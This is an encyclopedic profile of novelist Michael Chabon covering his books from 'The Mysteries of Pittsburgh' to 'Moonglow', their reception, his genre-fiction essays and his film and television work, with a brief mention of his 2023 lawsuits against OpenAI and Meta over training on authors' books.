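# Michael Chabon: His Novels, His Screen Work and the Lawsuits over AI Training

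## Who is Michael Chabon, and how did he come to win the Pulitzer Prize?

Michael Chabon (born 1963) is an American novelist and screenwriter. He won the 2001 Pulitzer Prize for Fiction for *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*, a novel about two cousins who create a comic-book superhero, and later ran the first season of the television series *Star Trek: Picard*. In September 2023 he was the first-named plaintiff in *Chabon v. OpenAI* and *Chabon v. Meta Platforms*. Both were proposed class actions, lawsuits in which a few people ask to represent many others in the same position. They accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, of training large language models on authors' books without permission. These AI systems learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and use them to produce new text.

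### *The Mysteries of Pittsburgh*

Chabon grew up in Columbia, Maryland, and in Pittsburgh. At 13, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Life of Wonder and Awe* (1995), he wrote a story in which Sherlock Holmes meets Captain Nemo, and the praise it earned got him hooked on writing. After a year at Carnegie Mellon University, he transferred to the University of Pittsburgh, where he studied under the novelist Chuck Kinder and earned a BA in 1984. From 1985 to 1987 he worked towards a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing at the University of California, Irvine.

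Chabon told *The Guardian* in 2010 how he learned to write: "I just copied the writers whose voices I was responding to." He added that this was probably the best way to learn. Those writers included F. Scott Fitzgerald, Philip Roth, Raymond Chandler and Jorge Luis Borges. In *On 'The Mysteries of Pittsburgh'*, the novelist Clifford Garstang summarises an essay that Chabon published in 2005 about that book, his first novel. Chabon had read Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and felt certain that it held the key to the novel he needed to write. He then picked up Roth's *Goodbye, Columbus* and started work under the influence of both.

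Accounts disagree about when Chabon started. The usual one is that he was a 21-year-old undergraduate in Pittsburgh. Garstang writes that he was 21 but had already graduated and felt exiled in California. Chabon turned 21 in May 1984, the year he took his degree, so the two versions are probably only months apart.

*The Mysteries of Pittsburgh* follows Art Bechstein, a gangster's son, through the summer after college, as he falls in love with a man and a woman and drifts closer to his father's criminal world. Chabon submitted the novel as his MFA thesis. One of his advisers, Donald Heiney, who wrote fiction under the name MacDonald Harris, sent the manuscript to a literary agent without telling him. The agent reportedly sold it for an advance of $155,000, at a time when most first novelists received less than $7,500. The Christian Science Monitor's *Able to leap over literary barriers in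 a single book* (2004) describes the advance as the highest ever paid for a literary debut.

The money made people suspicious. In the Los Angeles Times' *'The Mysteries of Pittsburgh' by Michael Chabon*, a contributor remembers colleagues passing around faxed pages of the first chapter. They all wanted to hate the book and found that they couldn't. It came out in 1988, when Chabon was 24, and became a bestseller. Reviewers were more divided. In reviews collected by LitLovers, a site for reading groups, *Publishers Weekly* admired the graceful style, while the novelist Alice McDermott complained in *The New York Times* that the voice was so eager to please that it seldom got below the surface of the story.

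### *Fountain City* and *Wonder Boys*

Chabon spent about the next five years on *Fountain City*, a novel he never finished. It was about an architect building a perfect baseball park in Florida, and also about Paris and cooking. It had several points of view, covered a long stretch of time and moved between continents. The manuscript grew to 1,500 pages with no end in sight. At one point he gave his agent and editor a 672-page draft, and they disliked it. He kept working on it, partly because he had already taken the publisher's money and was afraid of having to give it back.

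Chabon has given more than one explanation of what went wrong with the book. In October 2000 he told the Portland bookshop Powell's, in *Michael Chabon's Amazing Adventures*, that he had trusted his instincts about which themes belonged together but could not make them cohere. The following month, in The A.V. Club's interview *Michael Chabon*, he said he had never felt "conceptually on steady ground". He was also unlucky. An intimate, old-fashioned downtown ballpark was pure fantasy when he thought of it, but Baltimore and then Cleveland each built one, and the book lost one of its main premises.

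In *Diving into the Wreck*, Chabon (2025) describes how, years later, he planned to annotate the last complete draft of the failed novel line by line to help other writers. He got as far as chapter 4. The literary magazine *McSweeney's* printed the annotated chapters in 2010 as a booklet whose title dates the novel's wreck to February 1992.

After giving up on *Fountain City*, Chabon sat for hours in front of a blank screen until he pictured a troubled, melodramatic young man trying to kill himself. He wrote 50 pages within a couple of days and finished the new novel, *Wonder Boys* (1995), in about seven months, without telling his agent or publisher that he had dropped the old one. The book, later made into a film, is narrated by Grady Tripp, a Pittsburgh professor who published a successful novel seven years ago and is now 2,611 pages into the next. Chabon gave Tripp his own predicament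 and many traits of his old teacher Kinder, whose unfinished novel had reportedly passed 3,000 pages. Kirkus Reviews called the novel "mature and hilarious".

Jonathan Yardley of *The Washington Post* also liked it and called Chabon "the young star of American letters". But he thought Chabon had been writing too much about his own world, and that it was time to "break away from the first person and explore larger worlds". Chabon told Powell's that he took this to heart because it matched what he already thought.

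Yardley deserves only limited credit for Chabon's turn to a bigger subject. *Fountain City*, which Chabon had abandoned three years before the review appeared, was already the kind of large, many-voiced book Yardley wanted. Many of the ideas Chabon considered after *Wonder Boys* were smaller, and his agent seized on the one about comic books. This surprised Chabon, who had expected it to sound dumb to anyone who wasn't a fan.

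### *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*

The idea for *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*, Chabon's Pulitzer-winning novel, began with a box of old comics. He read comics avidly from about six to fifteen, then lost interest and sold his collection, except for one box that he carried around for fifteen years. When he opened it, after *Wonder Boys*, the smell of old paper brought back his childhood. At about the same time he read an article on Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, the creators of Superman, who had sold the rights to their character for what Chabon remembered as $100. He said in failbetter's *Interview with Michael Chabon* (2000) that their story was not the subject of his book, but that its mix of wild imagination, male partnership, popular art and commercial failure got him started.

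Much of the rest had come from his father, who was from Brooklyn and had told him about the radio shows, ballplayers and politicians of mid-century America. Chabon told The A.V. Club that his grandfather, a typographer at a New York plant that printed comics, used to bring them home by the bagful. Chabon grew up on some of the same stories as his father, because the thick "giant" issues he read as a boy reprinted comics from the Golden Age, the years around the Second World War when superheroes first caught on.

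Random House published *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*, a 639-page novel, in September 2000. In 1939 Joe Kavalier, a teenage art student who has trained as an escape artist, gets out of Nazi-occupied Prague in a coffin, alongside the Golem, the clay giant of Jewish legend. He reaches the Brooklyn bedroom of his cousin Sammy Klayman, who writes as Sam Clay. With Joe drawing and Sammy plotting, they invent a superhero called the Escapist for Sammy's employer, a novelty company. On his first cover, the Escapist punches Hitler in the jaw. The character is a huge success, but the company keeps most of the money.

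Joe wants his share so he can buy his family's way out of Europe. He secures a passage for his younger brother, but a German submarine sinks the ship on the eve of Pearl Harbor. Joe abruptly joins the Navy, leaving behind his pregnant lover, Rosa Saks. Sammy meanwhile has begun a secret affair with Tracy Bacon, the actor who plays the Escapist on the radio. Police raid a private party of gay men that the two are attending, and two federal agents find Sammy hiding and sexually abuse him. He ends the affair out of fear, marries Rosa and helps her raise Joe's son. Joe returns to New York after the war but keeps away from them until the boy comes across him. In the end, a Senate hearing on the dangers of comic books makes Sammy's homosexuality public, and he leaves alone for Los Angeles.

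The story covers about the same years as the Golden Age, from just after Superman's debut to the Senate hearings of 1954. Chabon tells it in the third person from several points of view, interrupted by prose versions of the cousins' comics. He added these fairly late. He told Powell's that because no reader had ever seen the Escapist, he narrated the character's adventures in the same rich language as the rest of the book, while keeping the way people talk in comics. Real people also appear in the novel. Chabon gave Salvador Dalí a part because he kept seeing his name in the old issues of *The New Yorker* he was reading for background.

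Sammy is embarrassed by comics, as most people in the trade were, but his cousin Joe thinks they can be art. Chabon told The A.V. Club that he took Joe's belief from Will Eisner, the creator of *The Spirit*, and that it was probably his only direct borrowing from a real artist. Chabon worried for a while that Eisner had not read the book or had not liked it, but Eisner told Phoenix New Times, in *The Man of Ink*, that it "captures the feel of the time".

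Escape is the novel's unifying theme, but by Chabon's account he did not plan it. He knew very little about escape artistry when he began. It turned up one day in Joe's past, he told failbetter, and he had to read about Houdini. He saw the connection with escapism, the standard complaint against comic books, only after that. The Golem also fits the theme, since like Superman it might rescue the helpless. Many of the young men who invented the superheroes were also Jewish.

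Still, the novel is fairly critical of the fantasy. The Escapist wins his war in the comics, but Joe cannot get one boy across the Atlantic. Joe's own escapes succeed, but each leaves somebody behind, first his family in Prague and then Rosa and the child. Joe also comes to doubt the violence he draws. Chabon told The A.V. Club that wartime comics were "incredibly jingoistic", and that once he was writing from Joe's point of view, he began to worry about the "inherent fascistic nature of the superhero". He said Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen* had explored the idea earlier and more fully.

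### How the novel got to Antarctica

Chabon let the Golem, Houdini and much else into *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay* trusting that they belonged there. He had written *Fountain City* the same way, and it frightened him to be doing it again. But he told The A.V. Club that this time he felt from the start that the period and the comics business gave him a solid kernel. For research, he spent a month in New York, read through bound volumes of *The New Yorker* from the 1930s and 1940s, and asked veteran comics artists what they had worn, how they had got to work and which brushes they had used. The novel took him four years and four months.

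The Antarctic chapters are a good example of this method because Chabon has explained them twice, 26 years apart, and the explanations don't quite match. Joe enlists hoping to fight the Nazis, but the Navy posts him to a remote base in Antarctica. In 2000 Chabon told Powell's that he had been looking for his own theater of war, since writers such as Norman Mailer and James Jones had lived through the others and written about them. He came across a reference to an American mission to Antarctica in 1941, meant to give the United States a foothold there in case the Axis powers tried to seize territory, and saw at once that he could use it.

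Chabon (2026), in his August essay *To the Kelvinator Station*, calls this standard account "at best, an approximation of the truth". He now writes that he chose Antarctica on impulse, and that by the time anyone asked him why, he could no longer say. He does know that he didn't want Joe to return to Europe after escaping it once. He also lists several probable influences. Two of his favorite works of fiction, Poe's *The Narrative of Arthur Gordon Pym* and Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, involve Antarctica. *Frankenstein*, which he connects with the Golem, has a polar frame. Superman and the pulp hero Doc Savage each had a Fortress of Solitude at one of the poles.

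At least one item on the list is more than hindsight, since he had mentioned Superman's fortress to Powell's in 2000. The two versions may also be compatible. The essay suggests that he had read about the American expedition years earlier, possibly in a secondhand copy of Jack Bursey's memoir *Antarctic Night*. He could easily have drawn on a half-remembered expedition when he needed a setting.

In 1998, after roughing out the scenes leading up to Joe's enlistment, Chabon drove from Berkeley to a lodge in the Santa Cruz Mountains for three weeks. He took photocopied pages about Admiral Richard Byrd's 1940–41 expedition, which the United States sent to Antarctica after Nazi Germany had claimed a large piece of the continent as "Neuschwabenland". Building on this real episode, he imagined that some conflict, or at least some maneuvering, might have gone on there during the war and remained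 classified afterwards. Readers would believe this only if he got the history and technology of polar exploration right, and for that kind of detail, he writes, "you went to the library".

Chabon could make up the rest. Antarctica appealed to him partly because it had not been a theater of war, so he would have no competition. In the finished novel, Joe enlists to fight Germans, but a blocked chimney fills the base with carbon monoxide, and he is one of only three survivors.

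Chabon's 2026 essay, written long after the events, contradicts an earlier statement of his on one point. In the essay, he writes that he had no plans to do this research on the Web, and that no novelist of the time would have relied on it for such things. But in 2000 he told failbetter that he relied heavily on the Web, and that it had saved his life many times while he was working on the book. He may have been thinking of different stages of the work, but he made the 2000 remark much closer to the events. In the same answer, he predicted that people would soon share novels the way they were then sharing music files, and that he would be "one of the people screaming about artists' rights". He admitted that he had cheerfully downloaded "Kung Fu Fighting" without paying the singer.

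### The prize

The novel became a bestseller, and critics praised it almost unanimously. In *The New York Times*, Ken Kalfus called it "a novel of towering achievement". In her November 2000 *Boston Globe* review, *A novel that actually matters*, Gail Caldwell admired Chabon's grasp of what mass culture had meant to people living through Hitler's rise and the war. But she found the book "unstoppably garrulous" and some of its subplots long-winded to the point of bombast, though she enjoyed even those. The novel was a finalist for the National Book Critics Circle Award and the PEN/Faulkner Award but won neither.

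Chabon won the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction in April 2001, when he was 37, for *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*. The prize, then worth $7,500, goes to a distinguished book by an American author, "preferably dealing with American life". Awards Archive's *2001 Pulitzer Prize* lists the other finalists as Joyce Carol Oates's *Blonde* and Joy Williams's *The Quick and the Dead*. A jury proposes the finalists and the Pulitzer board picks the winner. Gail Caldwell chaired the 2001 jury, and the other jurors were the novelists Richard Ford and Alison Lurie, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' page *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay, by Michael Chabon (Random House)*.

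Caldwell, who headed the jury, had already praised the book in print. The same year, the board gave Caldwell the Pulitzer for Criticism for a set of reviews that included the one of Chabon's novel. These ties probably don't explain the novel's win, though they were too close by most standards. The board made the final choice, and Caldwell's high opinion of the book was widely shared. That opinion has lasted, and in 2024 *The New York Times* ranked the novel sixteenth among the best books of the century so far.

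## What did he write after the Pulitzer, and why did he turn to genre fiction?

In 2002, the year after his Pulitzer, Chabon wrote the introduction to *McSweeney's Mammoth Treasury of Thrilling Tales* (2003), an anthology of new genre fiction that he edited. Genre fiction is written in a popular form such as the detective story, science fiction, fantasy or horror. Chabon confessed that he was bored with "the contemporary, quotidian, plotless, moment-of-truth revelatory story", including his own stories. In his introduction to *The Best American Short Stories 2005*, he defended entertainment as a serious aim. He combined the two introductions into one essay, "Trickster in a Suit of Lights", in *Maps and Legends* (2008).

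### The case for entertainment

Chabon argues that since about 1950 the short story has been confined to one genre, the plotless story about a moment of revelation. He compares this to a world in which everyone had agreed to publish no novels except nurse romances. American writers would still have produced a dozen or more masterpieces, he thinks, including an imaginary *Blitz Nurse* by Thomas Pynchon, but readers would be getting tired by now. Before then, a short story could just as well be a ghost story, a spy story or a sea story. Edith Wharton, Joseph Conrad and William Faulkner all wrote genre stories, and Henry James wrote enough ghost stories to fill a book.

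He blames the change partly on film, radio and television, which relied so heavily on the plot-driven genres that "genre" took on the bad reputation of mass entertainment. Meanwhile, the popular magazines that had printed such stories closed or stopped publishing fiction. Publishers and booksellers made things worse by treating genre as a matter of packaging. Vladimir Nabokov's *Ada* is full of alternate worlds, but booksellers don't shelve it with science fiction because it comes in a handsome literary paperback.

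He mainly disputes the belief that only genre fiction has formulas, pointing out that literary fiction has plenty of its own, such as the adulterous couple, the intercepted letter and the buried family secret.

Chabon proposes to widen the meaning of "entertainment" to cover every pleasure an attentive reader can get from literature, from the rhythm of a sentence to giant mutant rat people in the walls of an abbey. He writes, "I read for entertainment, and I write to entertain. Period." He sees entertainment as an exchange between writer and reader, and as the only sure way to feel that we have bridged the gap between two minds. He advises short-story writers to work on the borders between genres, like the tricksters of mythology, who cross boundaries and upset rules. He wants them to know a form's conventions well enough to play with them, whether they follow them or not.

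His choices for *The Best American Short Stories 2005* were fairly cautious. Publishers Weekly noted a haunted-house tale by Kelly Link and a story about online gaming by Cory Doctorow, but also regulars such as Alice Munro. Kirkus Reviews called the introduction refreshing and observed that most of the stories still came from *The New Yorker* and the other usual places.

The 2002 introduction had already annoyed people on both sides. VQR, a literary quarterly, collected some of the replies. Scott Edelman, the editor of *Science Fiction Weekly*, was bemused to hear that the kind of story he and many others were writing was dead. *Entertainment Weekly* thought it a strange time to ask for less thought and more action, when almost every other medium had already dropped introspection. Laura Miller, in *The New York Times Book Review*, was more sympathetic. Reading that year's prize anthologies,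 she kept wanting to ask the main character, "Is anything going to happen?" But she thought the lack of plot came from a deeper fault, that the characters were too passive to want anything much.

VQR's editor shared Chabon's complaint but doubted his solution, arguing that a story could have some action without "ghosts and Martians". The editor looked for fifteen exciting stories by young writers and found them remarkably easily. One was Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's "A Private Experience", about two women brought together by a riot in Nigeria. The ease of the search suggests that Chabon had exaggerated. His argument is stronger in the 2008 version, where he concedes that good writers kept producing genre stories but complains that the top literary magazines wouldn't print them.

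Another objection is that literature is not just one more genre. *Literature, Genre Fiction, and Standards of Criticism* argues that genres differ by type of plot, whereas literary works are grouped by theme or character. Chabon's list of literary conventions partly answers this, because it includes adultery and buried family secrets, which are also types of plot.

### From the essays to the books

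Chabon says he turned to the older kinds of story largely because of a crisis over his own short fiction, but he had liked genre fiction since childhood. As a boy he wrote a story in which Sherlock Holmes meets Captain Nemo, and in 1997 *Playboy* printed "In the Black Mill", a horror story he attributed to August Van Zorn, a pulp writer he had invented for *Wonder Boys*. The essays read more like a defense of what he had always liked than an account of a change in taste.

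*Summerland* (2002), his first novel after the Pulitzer, is a fantasy for younger readers. A boy who is terrible at baseball has to play it to save the world from Coyote, one of the tricksters Chabon later discussed in his essay. Reviews were mixed, but the book sold extremely well and won the Mythopoeic Fantasy Award. From 2004 to 2006, Dark Horse Comics also published an anthology series about the Escapist, the superhero from *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*, with stories presented as reprints from the character's fictional sixty-year history.

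In *The Final Solution* (2004), a short detective novel, a very old man investigates a crime in England towards the end of the Second World War. Chabon never names him, but the reader can guess that he is Sherlock Holmes. The case involves a Jewish refugee boy from Germany and his parrot. *Gentlemen of the Road* (2007) is a swashbuckler in the manner of Alexandre Dumas, set in the Caucasus around 1000. Its working title was "Jews with Swords", and it ran in *The New York Times Magazine* in fifteen weekly parts before coming out as a book.

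Critics disagreed about whether genre fiction was a good use of his talent. A *New York Times* reviewer thought "The Martian Agent", his 2003 science fiction story, would drive readers back to "the cold but reliable arms of The New Yorker", but conceded that he could write a detective story with literary merit. *The Village Voice* called *The Final Solution* ingenious, while *The Boston Globe* worried about novelists squandering their brilliance on comic books.

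Lev Grossman, a critic at *Time*, saw Chabon as part of a wider trend. In a review of *The Final Solution* that Lalami quotes in *High and Low*, he wrote that highbrow and lowbrow, "once kept chastely separate, are now hooking up", and named Margaret Atwood, Susanna Clarke and David Mitchell as examples. Quill & Quire reported that he later took the argument further in *The Wall Street Journal*, saying that Chabon and others were grafting the literary language of Modernism onto the narrative roots of genre fiction. But Grossman also had doubts. Edrants' *Lev Grossman* quotes him comparing Chabon's second McSweeney's anthology to a speakeasy where "socialites slum with gangsters" to improve everybody's street cred.

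Ruth Franklin was much harsher in a 2007 review in Slate, which begins by accusing Chabon of working hard to dig up "the decaying corpse of genre fiction", which serious writers had buried and left behind. She found "stunningly bad writing" in *Gentlemen of the Road*. She thought *The Final Solution* was sensitively written, but that it solved the crime at hand and could only gesture helplessly at the greater evil behind it. This is a fair description of the book, though perhaps not a fault. Its title is also the Nazis' name for the murder of the Jews, and Chabon may have wanted a story in which even the greatest detective can do nothing about that.

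The science fiction writer Ursula K. Le Guin answered Franklin's first sentence with a parody, quoted by Futurismic, in which something in wet training shoes climbs the stairs at night. Grossman's and Franklin's views were compatible. Grossman was right about the trend, since by 2007 Bookforum was describing the borrowing from popular forms as "a full-fledged literary movement". Franklin was asking whether Chabon's books were any good, and she thought *The Yiddish Policemen's Union*, the one she was reviewing, was very good.

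### *The Yiddish Policemen's Union*

*The Yiddish Policemen's Union* grew out of an essay Chabon published in 1997 about *Say It in Yiddish*, a 1958 phrasebook for travelers. He wondered in which country anyone could have used it, and some readers were furious with him for announcing the death of the language. While trying to imagine such a country, he had come across a real 1940 proposal to settle Jewish refugees in Alaska, and the idea stayed with him. He began the novel in February 2002, threw out a 600-page draft with the same characters and a completely different story, and published the book in May 2007.

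In reality, the Alaska plan failed, largely because Anthony Dimond, the territory's delegate to Congress, opposed it. In the novel, Dimond dies in a car crash, and Congress lets the refugees in. Two million Jews die in the Holocaust instead of six million. The new state of Israel lasts three months in 1948 before its enemies destroy it, and the district around coastal Sitka becomes a crowded Yiddish-speaking city, with 3.2 million people by the time of the story. But Congress has granted the settlement only "interim status" for sixty years, according to Christianity Today's review of *The Yiddish Policemen’s Union* (2007). The novel begins late in 2007, about two months before the land reverts to Alaska and most of the inhabitants have to find new homes.

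Meyer Landsman, an alcoholic homicide detective, lives in a cheap hotel where somebody has shot another guest, a heroin addict who used the leather straps of his prayer boxes as tourniquets. The victim turns out to be Mendel Shpilman, the son of a Hasidic rabbi who is also Sitka's most powerful crime boss. Many people had believed Mendel was the one man in his generation who might become the Messiah. Landsman investigates with his cousin Berko, who is half Tlingit (one of the region's Native peoples), and under his ex-wife Bina, who has just become his boss. They uncover a group, backed by an evangelical American government, that wanted to blow up the Muslim shrine on the site of the Temple in Jerusalem, rebuild the Temple and present Mendel as the Messiah. Berko's father shot Mendel, at Mendel's own request, to wreck the plan.

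A detective is a convenient guide to an invented country because, as the Strange Horizons reviewer pointed out, he has to be both an insider and an outsider and to visit every level of society. Landsman's investigation takes him from chess clubs to a replica of a Ukrainian village where the rabbi's followers live, so the reader learns how Sitka works without long explanations. The same reviewer called the book "the triumph of worldbuilding over plot".

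The plot matters because every solution in it is an answer to exile. The conspirators want to end the exile by force. The American agents who catch Landsman offer him a home in Sitka if he keeps quiet about the truth. He tells them that his homeland is in his hat and in his ex-wife Bina's tote bag. He accepts the bargain, but by the end he is back with Bina and calling a journalist.

The chessboard beside Mendel's body shows a problem he had set to tell his killer how he felt, though Landsman takes it for an unfinished game. Mendel was in zugzwang, a position in which a player must move but has no good move. Writing about *The Yiddish Policemen's Union* in the *London Review of Books*, Adam Thirlwell traces the problem to Nabokov's memoir *Speak, Memory*. Nabokov connected it with May 1940, when a bribe had just got him the exit visa he needed to cross the Atlantic, and Thirlwell takes it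 as an emblem of exile. The problem also fits Sitka, whose people have to leave and have nowhere good to go.

Thirlwell thinks the invented history lets Chabon write about Jews without treating them as martyrs. Yiddish in the novel is a living language that keeps producing slang. Characters call a gun a *sholem*, the word for peace, as a pun on the English "piece", and a cell phone a *shoyfer*, after the ram's horn. Thirlwell also likens noir, the bleak crime fiction that Chabon took from Raymond Chandler and Dashiell Hammett, to the belief in a possible Messiah in each generation, because in both people have already missed happiness.

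Thirlwell still called the novel "charming, flawed and exhausting". Chabon's elaborate comparisons make "pure plot" alternate with "pure padding", and the marriage, which Thirlwell considers the real story, gets too little time. Chabon also has to fit the background into awkward flashbacks. One conspirator who can't speak supposedly writes an entire chapter on a legal pad in about fifteen minutes.

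Franklin was more enthusiastic. She wrote that Chabon had finally made genres "expand to take him in" instead of squeezing his imagination into them. Despite her opening sentence, this is close to what he had asked for in his essays. She worried that so many of the jokes depend on knowing Yiddish and Jewish history that he had written a mass entertainment "largely inaccessible to the masses". This proved exaggerated, since the novel entered the *New York Times* bestseller list at number two and stayed for six weeks.

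There were also doubts about its depth. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *His brio needs more of Bellows braininess* (2007), the reviewer admired the style but felt a "minor intellectual letdown" and wondered whether there was much meaning behind the fun. In *Michael Chabon’s Imaginary Jews*, Myers (2008) saw Chabon as having become a Jewish novelist by deciding in midcareer to reinvent himself. Myers may be right about the timing, but Chabon had grown up hearing his mother's parents speak Yiddish.

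In 2008 the book won the Hugo and Nebula awards for best novel, the main prizes in science fiction. Fans vote for the Hugo and professional writers for the Nebula, so both fans and writers in the field that Edelman had defended against Chabon had now honored his work. The novel also won the Sidewise Award for alternate history and was shortlisted for the Edgar, a prize for mysteries. *Chabon, Michael*, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, says that the label "Mainstream Writer of SF" has suited him less and less.

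### *Telegraph Avenue* and *Moonglow*

After three books of adventure and detection, Chabon told *The Washington Post* in 2007 that he felt the urge to do "something more mainstream". *Telegraph Avenue* (2012) is set in 2004 on the border between Oakland and Berkeley. Archy Stallings, who is Black, and Nat Jaffe, who is Jewish, own a used-record shop, and a former football star plans to open a megastore two blocks away. Their wives work together as midwives and risk losing their hospital privileges after a home birth goes wrong. Archy's teenage son, whom he has never acknowledged, also turns up.

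Chabon told *The Guardian* that two years into the book he was "completely stymied" and thought it "an utter flop". He kept the characters, discarded nearly everything else and invented a new story for them. He had rescued *The Yiddish Policemen's Union* in much the same way. He had held on to *Fountain City* for much longer, so he had apparently learned to give up a plot sooner.

Chabon described *Telegraph Avenue* as a "unification" of his earlier realistic style and his later genre writing. He felt free to let the story verge on crime fiction, magic realism or martial arts while still writing about marriage, birth and a failing shop. Realism, he said, "was another genre for me now". He had made the same argument about literary fiction in his essays, but here he applied it to his own work. The novelist Attica Locke called the novel magnificent, but Ron Charles of *The Washington Post* thought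 large parts of it read as if Chabon were "being paid by the word".

Chabon played with the conventions of memoir in *Moonglow* (2016). In 1989 his maternal grandfather, dying and on strong painkillers, began telling him stories about his life. The novel's narrator, Mike, is a writer much like Chabon, sitting at a similar bedside. The unnamed grandfather in the novel is a soldier, engineer and rocket enthusiast who marries a troubled Jewish survivor from France. Mike tells the story out of order, as an old man might remember it, starting with an arrest.

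In his author's note to *Moonglow*, Chabon jokes that he kept to the facts except where they didn't fit memory, the needs of the story or the truth as he preferred to understand it. Readers therefore get the intimacy of a family memoir but can't use the book as evidence of what happened to his family. In *The New York Times*, A. O. Scott called it beautiful and suggested it could be described as "a novel, a memoir, a pack of lies, a mishmash". Michiko Kakutani, in the same paper, found it compelling when it stuck to the grandparents but too discursive elsewhere. The book was a finalist for the National Book Critics Circle Award.

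### Essays, anthologies and the newsletter

Besides *Maps and Legends*, Chabon has published two collections about family life, *Manhood for Amateurs* (2009) and *Pops* (2018), and *Bookends* (2019), which gathers introductions and afterwords he wrote for other people's books. He also edited two anthologies with his wife, the novelist Ayelet Waldman. In *Kingdom of Olives and Ash* (2017), writers including Dave Eggers and Geraldine Brooks report on the Israeli occupation of the West Bank and Gaza. *Fight of the Century* (2020) collects pieces on landmark American Civil Liberties Union cases.

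*Moonglow* is still his latest novel. When it came out, he told the American Booksellers Association that his next work of fiction would be a long overdue follow-up to *Summerland*, though not a sequel. That book has not appeared, and Chabon does not seem to have published or announced any other new book in 2025 or 2026.

He has kept writing essays, including one on newspaper comic strips for *The New York Review of Books* in November 2024. Much of his recent work appears in his Substack newsletter, *Tragic Magic*, subtitled "Field Notes of a Serial Enthusiast", which the directory Reletter lists at about two issues a week. The newsletter includes music playlists, a series called "Novelandia Without a Map" and pieces about his own books, such as one for the 25th anniversary of *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*. In September 2025 Chabon offered paying subscribers the annotated chapters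 of *Fountain City*, which had long been almost impossible to find and which he admitted he had more or less forgotten about.

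## What has he written for film and television?

Chabon has written for the screen since the mid-1990s, but for most of that time little of his work got made. He shares writing credits on only two feature films, *Spider-Man 2* (2004) and *John Carter* (2012). He has done better in television, where he helped create *Unbelievable* (2019) and *Star Trek: Picard* (2020). Other people have adapted three of his novels, two as films and one as an opera.

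### Adaptations by other people

The producer Scott Rudin asked Chabon to adapt *Wonder Boys*. Chabon said he was too busy writing *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*, and Steve Kloves wrote the script instead. Curtis Hanson directed the film, which came out in 2000 with Michael Douglas as the novelist who can't finish his book. Critics praised it, but it lost money.

Chabon had no part in making the 2008 film of his novel *The Mysteries of Pittsburgh*. Rawson Marshall Thurber directed it, and the cast included Peter Sarsgaard and Sienna Miller. In a joke for Chabon's readers, two characters stock a bookstore with the works of August Van Zorn, a horror writer Chabon invented.

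The composer Mason Bates and the librettist Gene Scheer made *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay* into an opera. Indiana University staged it in November 2024, and the Metropolitan Opera in New York opened its season with it in September 2025. By then, Hollywood had tried for more than twenty years to film the novel, without success.

Producers have bought the film rights to several of his other books without filming them. Rudin acquired the rights to *The Yiddish Policemen's Union* in 2002, five years before it was published, and reported in 2008 that the Coen brothers would write and direct it. Ten years later Chabon doubted that they ever would. He said they had in effect chosen to make *A Serious Man* instead and didn't want to make another film with such similar themes. Miramax bought the rights to *Summerland* and to a collection of eight genre stories that Chabon had not yet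 written.

### Film scripts

In 1994 Chabon pitched *The Gentleman Host* to Rudin. It was a romantic comedy about elderly Jewish passengers on a third-rate cruise ship. Rudin bought it and developed it with him, but the film was never made, partly because a similar comedy, *Out to Sea*, came out in 1997. Chabon also pitched ideas for films about the X-Men and the Fantastic Four, but the studios rejected them.

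*Kavalier & Clay* came much closer to being filmed. Rudin bought the film rights, and this time Chabon agreed to write the screenplay. He spent 16 months on it in 2001 and 2002, nearly a third as long as he had spent on the novel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Michael Chabon teleports into television with 'Star Trek: Picard'* (2020), the film was approved in 2006, actors had been cast and the production designer had moved to London, but it still wasn't made. Chabon told the paper he had gone into screenwriting with a "mercenary attitude" to protect himself from being crushed, but then made "the mistake of starting to really care" about writing good screenplays.

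Chabon wrote a draft of *Spider-Man 2*, and about a third of it reportedly survived in the finished film. He shares the story credit, and Alvin Sargent has the screenplay credit. The director, Sam Raimi, hoped to hire Chabon for the sequel, but he never worked on it. Chabon also revised an existing script for *John Carter*, Disney's film of Edgar Rice Burroughs's Mars stories, and felt constrained by the source material.

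Disney had earlier hired him to write *Snow and the Seven*, a martial-arts version of *Snow White*, and then replaced him. He said sarcastically that the producers wanted to go in "more of a fun direction". In 2015 he agreed to revise another Disney project, *Bob the Musical*, which is not among his credits.

In April 2021, after *The Hollywood Reporter* published allegations that Rudin had abused his employees, Chabon publicly apologized for having said nothing. He wrote that in their twenty years of working together he had "regularly, even routinely" heard Rudin shout at and insult his staff.

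### "Calypso" and "Q&A"

Chabon told the Jewish Journal that he first saw *Star Trek* at age four with his father. He became a fan at ten, thanks to a teenage babysitter who brought him fan magazines from a convention. She was Black, and she told him how much Lieutenant Uhura, a Black officer on the starship *Enterprise*, meant to her.

Chabon began writing for *Star Trek* in 2018, when Akiva Goldsman asked him for an episode of *Short Treks*, a series of mostly stand-alone stories under twenty minutes long. Goldsman was a producer of *Star Trek: Discovery* and had been working with Chabon on a film project. Chabon's first episode, "Calypso", was also his first television script to reach the screen.

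In "Calypso", the starship *Discovery* has waited in empty space for a thousand years, and its computer, Zora, has become conscious. She rescues a soldier named Craft from an escape pod. She has only a voice and, later, a holographic body, but the two keep each other company and dance together. She begins to fall in love with him, but he has a family to return to. The story comes from the *Odyssey*, in which the nymph Calypso keeps Odysseus on her island for years until the gods order her to release him. Zora lets Craft go without being ordered to, giving him the ship's last shuttle even though she knows she will be alone again.

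In an interview with Britt, *Michael Chabon Says Parents Must Believe in a Sci-Fi Future*, Chabon described the episode as "about the possibility of forming a relationship with a machine". He said it was not a Pygmalion story, after the myth of a sculptor who falls in love with his own statue, but closer to *Brief Encounter*, the 1945 film about two people who meet, fall in love and have to part. The comparison is a good one because it makes Zora an equal partner, with as much to lose as Craft.

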